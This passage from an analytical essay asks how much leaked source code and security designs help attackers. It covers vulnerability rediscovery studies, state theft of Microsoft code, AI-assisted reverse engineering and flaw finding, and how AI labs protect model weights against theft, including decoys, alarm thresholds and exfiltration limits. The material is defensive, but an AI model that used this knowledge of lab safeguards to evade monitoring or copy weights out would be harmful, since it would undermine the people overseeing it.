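Flaws in closed software also stayed out of public view for about as long as flaws in open software. This fits Anderson's argument that open and closed software are equivalent under ideal conditions, but the comparison used only 127 exploits, too few to rule out a moderate difference. The data also didn't include how long the group had searched for each flaw, and source code should help most by shortening that search.

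Experts disagree about how much that time matters. Schneier (2010) called the Russian deal a bad idea in *Russian Intelligence Gets Source Code to Windows 7*, but a commenter, Michael Lynn, replied that it would hardly help Russia find flaws. Lynn, who claimed long professional experience, wrote that the best hackers could already find what they needed in the binaries, and that an attacker with one exploit nobody else knows about can do as much as one with a hundred. He thought the source would bring in some less skilled people and would be more useful for writing malware that hides inside Windows.

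Another commenter, Clive Robinson, answered that what matters is how fast an attacker can find flaws, because defenders eventually notice and fix the ones attackers use. Robinson added that the source reveals the habits of individual programmers. An attacker who learns what mistakes a programmer tends to make can look for them in that person's other work.

Ablon and Bogart's data give Lynn some support. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average before an outsider disclosed the flaw, although a quarter lasted less than about a year and a half. When exploits last this long, an agency could manage with a few in reserve. Capable attackers may therefore already know of enough flaws to gain little from a leak, even if they haven't found the ones it would reveal.

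### Would another reader find the same flaws?

If capable attackers had already found most of the flaws in a program, anyone who searched it after a leak would mostly find the same ones. Researchers have measured how often two parties independently find the same flaw, though not after a leak:

| Researchers | What they counted as a second discovery | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | An outsider publicly disclosed a flaw that BUSBY held | 0.87% in 90 days, 5.76% in a year, about 40% over 14 years |
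| Herr and colleagues | Two parties reported the same serious flaw in the Chrome browser | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | The same, for the Firefox browser | 14% |
| Herr and colleagues | The same, for Android | 21.9% |

Herr and colleagues also describe a 2005 paper by Andy Ozment, who found that just under 8% of the flaws in Microsoft's bulletins from 2002 to 2004 had more than one credited finder.

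The rates differ largely because the researchers measured different things. Experts had chosen BUSBY's flaws for use in attacks. Ablon and Bogart suggest that such experts look for different flaws, and use different techniques, from people who report flaws publicly. Herr and colleagues counted any two parties who reported the same serious flaw, including Google's own automated tests. People who run similar tools on the same browser are more likely to find the same flaws.

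Each method also misses some discoveries. As Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out, the RAND study measured how often flaws became public. If a rival agency found one of BUSBY's flaws and kept quiet, the study would not have counted the discovery. Herr and colleagues could detect a second discovery only if someone reported it before the vendor published a fix, since few people report a flaw that is already public. They still rejected RAND's yearly figure as too low, and noted that RAND's dataset was small and secret.

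Even at the Android rate, more than three-quarters of the flaws had only one known finder. Such low overlap suggests that many flaws remain undiscovered. Suppose two equally skilled teams each find 20 flaws in a program, with only two in common. The second team found 10% of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about 10% of all the flaws, which puts the total near 200. Together the teams have found only 38, so a third team would mostly find new ones. This estimate is too low if both teams tended to find the same easy flaws, and too high if they searched in different places.

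New readers of leaked code would therefore probably find flaws that even expert attackers had missed. The overlap might be higher after a leak than in these studies, because many people would search the same files at the same time. Herr and colleagues similarly mention that when a well-known researcher reports flaws in a component, other researchers who see this search it too.

Ablon and Bogart offer two explanations for low overlap, with opposite implications for leaks. If flaws are plentiful, a capable attacker can always find another in the binary and has little use for the source. If flaws are rare and very hard to find, anything that speeds up the search is valuable, even to an intelligence agency. Each explanation could be true of different products. In either case, capable attackers probably don't already know the flaws in a program, though they may not need to know more of them.

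### Why states still steal source code

Some capable attackers have taken source code, which suggests that they find it useful. The SolarWinds intruders, whom US officials linked to the Russian government, viewed and copied some of Microsoft's code in 2020. SecurityWeek reports that they first reached the code in late November. Microsoft discovered them in December, and they kept trying to get back in until January 2021, but failed.

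The code they downloaded came from Azure, Intune and Exchange, whereas the known Russian licence agreement covered Windows, Office and SQL Server. The intruders may therefore have taken code that Russia could not already read. Azure and Intune also run mainly on Microsoft's own servers, where outsiders have no binary to examine, so even an excellent reverse engineer would learn something from their source code.

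The intruders had an obvious use for the Azure identity code. According to iTnews' *SolarWinds hackers studied Microsoft authentication, email source code*, in their wider campaign they added new Azure identities to victims' systems and gave existing ones more rights, largely to steal e-mail. iTnews says the group could have searched its copies of the code for vulnerabilities, made versions with new flaws, or studied the program's logic for ways to attack customers.

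But they were apparently searching mainly for passwords and keys. Copying files takes little effort once an intruder is inside, so the theft doesn't prove that they expected to find valuable flaws. The intruders at F5 took its records of unfixed flaws as well as code, and those records may have been more useful to them than the code.

The same Russian group got into some of Microsoft's source code repositories again in 2024. Dark Reading's *Russia-Sponsored Cyberattackers Infiltrate Microsoft's Code Base* (2024) reports that the group used secrets from e-mails it had stolen earlier. Microsoft thought the group might be working out where to attack next. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga warned that access to source code could lead to new zero-days. Nobody seems to have publicly traced an attack to code from either intrusion, but a careful state group would leave little evidence of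 how it had found a flaw.

These thefts are evidence against the argument when the code runs only on its owner's servers. They are weaker evidence when anyone can buy the product, because the intruders apparently had other reasons for being in the repositories.

### What AI can find in closed binaries

The argument also assumes that reading binaries takes rare skill, but AI has made this much less true. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its models on SRE-Bench, a test of understanding compiled programs. By October 2026, GPT-6 Astra could fully solve 88.0% of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. With four attempts, Astra solved 99.2%.

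AI can also find real flaws this way. Lee, Kim and Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*, tested AI agents on Windows components that contained 64 vulnerable functions. Their own specialised system found all 64. General coding agents, including Claude Code, found at least 49, and the best conventional analysis tool found at most 35. The specialised system also produced a confirmed crash in 67.5% of cases. The general agents never did, so in May 2026 proving that a flaw was real still required more than a standard agent.

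By the end of the year such searches could be very quick. *To the Frontier and Back Again* (McIntosh, 2026) describes how leading AI models, with some human help, found a confirmed Windows zero-day in 76 minutes, starting from an empty folder and a goal. McIntosh then tried open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. GLM found the flaw unaided, and most of the others found it with a hint. Most also built a working demonstration of an attack. The open-weight models needed more technical help than the leading models, but refusals were much less of an obstacle.

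*AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security company Intezer used AI to write replacement source code for the office chat program Slack and for Apple's Finder, working from the binaries and the vendors' documents, and then added a new feature to Slack. An attacker with a rebuilt version would gain less from a leak of the original, but the original would still contain the programmers' comments, which pointed readers towards real flaws in the leaked Windows 2000 and Claude Code source.

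### What AI can find in source code

AI is also very good at finding flaws in source code, and using it for this takes even less skill. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (November 2026), a reporter with no coding experience, described finding a critical flaw in six hours with two free AI models. The flaw was in an add-on that more than 40,000 sites used with the website software WordPress. WordPress add-ons are normally distributed as readable code, so Otto didn't need to decompile anything.

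Otto reported the flaw, but some people publish the flaws they find. In June 2026 an anonymous researcher called bikini released exploits for at least 15 products without warning the vendors, according to SC Media's *Anonymous researcher dumps zero-day exploits for multiple software products* (2026). Bikini claimed to have used AI to find the flaws. Some were minor, but attackers soon exploited at least two. The article names two serious flaws, both in open-source projects, libssh2 and Gitea.

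Results on open-source projects may exaggerate what AI could do with leaked commercial code. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* notes that language models do best on material like their training data, which includes widely used open-source projects. A vendor's private code may be less familiar to them, though a decompiled binary is probably even less so. The article also warns that models that catch nearly every real bug tend to report convincing flaws in correct code. Someone still has to check the results, as Phoenix Security did with Claude Code.

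### Does cheap reading make a leak less harmful or more?

AI could make leaks less important by reducing the advantage of searching the source over searching a binary. In the test by Doria and colleagues, the leading models showed no significant gain from having the source. That test did not involve finding flaws, but if the same is true of finding them, a leak now helps users of the best models less than it would have helped a human analyst. The advantage has probably shrunk, but nobody appears to have compared how quickly an AI finds flaws in a large product with and without its source, so the size of the change is unknown.

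A leak could still do more damage than before, because attackers can now afford far more searching. Anderson's model makes it possible to compare the two effects. With the source, an attacker who spends *a* hours on a program that defenders have tested for *t* hours expects to find about K × a/t flaws, and without it only 1/λ as many. The number of flaws that a leak adds is the difference:

K × (a/t) × (1 − 1/λ)

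Suppose K is 100 and defenders with the source have tested the program for 1,000,000 hours. An attacker can afford 1,000 hours, and λ is 4, within the range of 3 to 5 that Anderson cited. Then suppose AI gives the attacker the equivalent of 100 times as many hours for the same money and cuts λ to 2. The numbers are invented, but they show how the result depends on who uses AI:

| Situation | Flaws found without the source | Flaws found with the source | Added by a leak |
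|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| Only the attacker uses AI | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| The vendor's testing also increases 100 times | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

If only the attacker uses AI, secrecy becomes less effective, because the attacker can find half as many flaws without the source as with it. Yet the leak lets the attacker find about 67 times as many additional flaws as it did before AI. If the vendor has searched its own code just as thoroughly and fixed what it found, the leak exposes slightly fewer additional flaws than it did before AI. Whether the vendor did this before the leak therefore matters more than the exact size of λ.

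The third row also applies only if customers install the fixes. For old phones and other products that no longer get updates, the second row is more accurate, however well the vendor searches its current code. Attackers of these products don't need a leak, though, because they can use published flaws or run AI on the binary.

AI has also blurred the distinction between weak and strong attackers, on which the original argument depends. In 2004 a weak attacker could do little with either the Windows binary or its source, and had to wait for someone like gta to publish an exploit. Now a weak attacker can use a free model to search readable code and, with some help, a model running at home to search a binary. For software that anyone can download, a leak probably still helps weak attackers more than it helps an intelligence agency, though the difference would be larger if they couldn't use AI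 on the binary. If a program runs only on its owner's servers, a leak helps weak and strong attackers alike, because neither had a binary to search.

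## What the leaks suggest about an AI lab's security design

An AI lab's internal defences resemble a program that runs only on its owner's servers, because outsiders have no copy to examine. They mainly protect the weights of the lab's models. The staff who build and check the defences need a written description of them. No lab appears to have publicly lost a full description of its defences, so any estimate of the likely damage has to rely on other companies' leaks.

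### What the design contains

Two public documents show what such a description would cover. For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, drafted a standard for defending a lab against the most capable states, with help from security engineers at frontier labs. A lab's confidential version would fill in the details:

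- Network layout. The draft standard keeps weights in "weight enclaves", groups of machines inside a larger network that has no connection to outside networks. A real layout would show where each enclave is and what connects to it.
- Access rules. RAND suggests letting no more than 20 people copy the weights and requiring at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code.
- Staff roles. The draft standard sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Only people at the top level may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and at least two authorised people must always be present.
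- Suppliers. An inventory records what each supplier provides and how much the lab depends on it.
- Alarm settings. These determine what triggers an alert, such as an unusually long connection or a sudden rise in outgoing data.
- Exceptions. A lab might let an old server skip a login check until engineers can replace it.
- Known gaps. RAND recommends keeping a risk register, a list of the security risks the lab has identified.

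An AI lab's security design is mostly design knowledge, but its list of gaps records flaws. Exceptions to the security rules can be just as useful to an intruder, because they are weaknesses the lab has decided to tolerate. A well-kept design contains no embedded secrets such as passwords, though LastPass's stolen files included some readable ones.

The description of a security design is also much harder to contain than the weights. RAND gives 400 kilobytes an hour as an example of a safe limit on data leaving a server that holds weights. At that rate a one-terabyte model would take about 285 years to copy, but a four-megabyte design document would take ten hours. An employee could also remember the important parts. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with the techniques that labs use to build better models, which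 exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Experts consulted for the paper thought that even weak attackers had a good chance of obtaining these techniques through people. A security design presumably leaks in much the same ways.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND concentrated on weights because they are the product of all the computing power, data and research that went into a model, and a thief needs little else to use them. It lists 38 ways to steal them, from attacking unpatched software to bribing staff and breaking in with weapons. Experts estimated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. RAND then defined five security levels, each intended to stop one class of attacker and everyone weaker:

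| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Leading state groups, in the kind of operation they can run over 100 times a year | 4 |
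| SL5 | The most capable states, in the handful of operations they consider most important | 8 |

A layer counts as independent if the security team believes it would hold even if all the others failed. The number of independent layers rises because states have stocks of zero-days and can be expected to defeat some layers without warning. RAND's experts largely agreed about the lower security levels but not about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

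In 2024 RAND judged that no lab could yet reach SL5. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. They plan for an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Lapsus$, by comparison, had eight to ten known members.

### What labs publish and what they may withhold

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish some of this in a safety framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The requirement covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The framework must describe how the company approaches "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders,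 but the law does not require a network map or a list of alarm settings.

Companies may also redact what they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The redaction clause does not require anyone outside the company to approve the cuts.

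The law is weaker on reporting thefts. A company must report stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury, and the reports are exempt from California's public records law. A lab could therefore lose its weights without the public learning of it through these reports. Anthropic (2026) has since proposed a definition of such incidents that would include any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights, whether or not anyone is hurt.

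Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic says its framework covers how it protects model weights. It had already published a list of the attackers that one of its security standards is meant to stop. The list, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), includes criminal groups, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic left theft by more determined state attackers to a higher standard that it expected to need later, and it said so publicly, even though foreign intelligence agencies could read it.

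Other companies have said less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some developers have made no public commitments on security. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for only a "high-level description" of signatories' safety measures, according to a comparison by the AI evaluation group METR (2025).

RAND thought that companies know things about their security that they cannot responsibly tell outsiders. At SL4, it recommended treating important details of the system that protects model weights as sensitive, and running some monitoring systems that most employees can't see. But it also warned against leaving everything to one company's security team, whose mistaken view could harm people far outside the company. Thiergart and colleagues similarly describe the network's architecture openly in their standard, but leave the thresholds that trigger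 action against staff to a separate document.

### Reasons to expect little damage

The closest precedent for a public leak of a security design is probably the Twitch leak, which exposed the security team's threat models. No attack using them has been confirmed. In other leaks, knowledge of a design has rarely led to documented attacks on its own, and a lab can change any passwords that leak with it. Attackers who can buy logins and deceive staff, as Lapsus$ did, have less need for a network map.

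Some of the best defences also work just as well when the attacker knows about them. At SL4, RAND recommends hardware that limits how much data can leave the machines holding the weights, for example to 5% of the weights' size per year. An attacker who had read the design would still need 20 years to copy all the weights. Part of a model or a compressed copy might be enough for an attacker, so RAND advises labs to set such limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. Some of RAND's experts doubted that such limits work or thought they would disrupt research too much, but both objections apply whether or not the limit is secret.

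A decoy, by contrast, depends on secrecy. RAND suggests leaving a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee uses, with an alarm that goes off if anyone opens it. An attacker who knows which copy is fake will leave it alone. But many of RAND's experts thought decoys ineffective, so a lab that relied heavily on them would have a problem even without a leak.

RAND also advises any lab at SL3 or above to give an elite outside team the full design and code, then pay it to attack. Without such a test, a lab doesn't know how much a leak would weaken its defences. Passing the test is some evidence that they don't depend on obscurity.

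### Reasons to expect more

Most of the leaks on record involve products with many users. If leaked Windows code helps attackers, the evidence may turn up on thousands of computers. A lab's security design describes a single target, so it would be useless to most criminals, and an attacker could use it successfully once without creating a pattern that anyone could notice.

An AI lab also faces different attackers. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew of had never become public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but this is only mildly reassuring because such a theft might also stay secret. LastPass is a better precedent than Twitch for a patient thief who keeps the documents private. The material stolen from LastPass helped the intruder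 choose which employee to attack.

A lab also can't change its security design as quickly as a software company can patch a flaw. According to Thiergart and colleagues, secure buildings and hardware must be planned years in advance, and chip makers have to include some security features before they manufacture a chip. A lab can change staff routines faster than buildings, but it can't quickly replace the few people it trusts with its weights. Someone who stole the design could therefore still be using it long after the lab discovered the theft.

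Few outsiders have been able to study an AI lab's security design, so a leak may reveal a lot. Attackers can't buy a copy of a lab's internal network to practise on, so under Swire's model secrecy should protect the network better than it protected a product like Claude Code. An attacker with the stolen design could learn much about the network without entering it, with less risk of being noticed.

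Finally, an attacker may need to succeed only once. A vendor can patch a flaw after the first attack and protect most of its other customers, but a lab can't recall stolen weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could remove the model's safeguards and distribute the result widely. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing models from Meta and Mistral. The later report presumably did not count these as thefts because people who had been given copies passed them on.

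A simple calculation shows how these differences could add up. Suppose a lab has four independent layers of defence and an attacker has a 10% chance of getting through each one:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

Suppose an attacker must get past four independent layers of security and has a 10% chance at each. The overall chance of success is one in 10,000. If a stolen design document raises the chance at each layer to 20%, the overall chance becomes 16 in 10,000, which is 16 times as high but still small. If the document instead reveals an exception that lets the attacker skip three of the layers, the chance rises to 10%, a thousand times the original. These percentages are invented, and a real attacker can try more than once, but the example shows why a single line about an exception could matter more than the rest of the document.

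Judging by past leaks, ordinary criminals would probably do very little with a lab's security design. The leaks are a much weaker guide to what a state would do if it wanted one lab's weights and kept the design to itself. The few known thefts in which the thieves kept the material private suggest that the danger would then depend on which parts of the design the state had.

### Sorting a ten-item design document

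To work out which parts of its security design need secrecy, it helps a lab to ask whether each part grants access by itself, how fast the lab can change it, and whether an outsider could learn it anyway. The table applies these questions to a hypothetical lab that runs its own data centre.

| Item | Opens anything by itself? | Time to change | Could an outsider learn it anyway? | Best treatment |
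|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The kinds of attacker the lab plans for | No | Years, if it means stronger defences | Yes, some labs publish this | Publish |
| 2. A rule that two people must approve each copy of the weights | No | Days | Yes, it is standard advice | Publish |
| 3. A hardware limit on data leaving the weight servers | No | Months | The method, but not the exact figure | Publish the method |
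| 4. A map of the network around the weight servers | No | Months to years | Very little of it | Keep secret |
| 5. Names and shifts of the 20 people who can copy the weights | No | Months | Some names, but not the full list | Keep secret |
| 6. Suppliers of the locks, servers and encryption devices | No | Months to years | Partly, from contracts and job adverts | Keep the full list secret |
| 7. Alarm thresholds and the location of decoys | No | Hours | Only by risking detection | Keep secret and change often |
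| 8. An old test server that skips the hardware-key check | Nearly | Days | Perhaps, by probing | Close it, and keep it secret until then |
| 9. An unrepaired flaw in the software that guards the weight servers | Nearly | Days to months | Perhaps, if the software is on sale | Repair it, and keep it secret until then |
| 10. The recovery password for that software | Yes | Minutes | No | Replace it and store it elsewhere |

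The last three items would be the most dangerous on the day of a leak, but secrecy is only a stopgap for them. Once the lab closes the test server, repairs the flaw and replaces the password, the leaked page is of little use to an attacker. If the lab does this routinely, a thief who steals last year's document will find that most of the weaknesses it lists have been fixed. A lab that relies on secrecy instead of making repairs will accumulate a long list of weaknesses that attackers can still exploit, much as Bellovin and Bush warned.

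Items 4, 5 and 6 should stay secret the longest, although none of them gives access to anything, because the lab can't change them quickly and an outsider would struggle to assemble them. The staff list is the clearest case, because it would show an intruder like the one at LastPass whose home computer to attack. The suppliers' identities matter for a similar reason. An attacker who knows which encryption device the lab uses can buy one and search it for flaws in private.

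Item 7 is unusual because it is easy to change but still worth hiding. If an alarm goes off when an account reads more than two gigabytes in a day, an intruder who knows this will stay under the limit. The lab can set a new threshold within hours, but only if it knows about the leak, and CrowdSec took almost four months to discover that someone had copied its code. Changing the thresholds regularly, without waiting for evidence of a theft, limits how long a stolen copy stays accurate.

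The answers would differ for another lab or another attacker. If the lab rented its servers, the cloud company's staff would already know part of the network map. A state might learn the names in item 5 through its own informants, so hiding them would only delay the state. Delay still has some value if the lab uses the time to strengthen its defences.

The items are also more dangerous together. The map shows that the flaw in item 9 is on the path to the weights, and the staff list shows whose laptop could reach it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalising a lab's research techniques, so that each person and system gets only the part they need. The same approach would suit a security design, since a supplier's engineer needs only the page about one device and most researchers need only the rules they have to follow.

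If the document is split up, people who see only their own part may miss a weakness in how two parts work together. Some people, including the outside testers RAND recommends, therefore have to review the whole document, and each reviewer's copy is another that a thief could steal. It seems a reasonable compromise to have a small group work with the full design on computers that hold nothing else.

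SB 53 allows roughly this division. A lab could publish the first three items in its framework and redact any details from items 4 to 9 on cybersecurity grounds. It could also explain that it had withheld its alarm thresholds, for example, because an intruder could use them to avoid detection. That explanation would give an attacker no useful information. Redacting the first three items as well would add little protection and would prevent outsiders from judging whether the lab's defences matched the attackers it expects.
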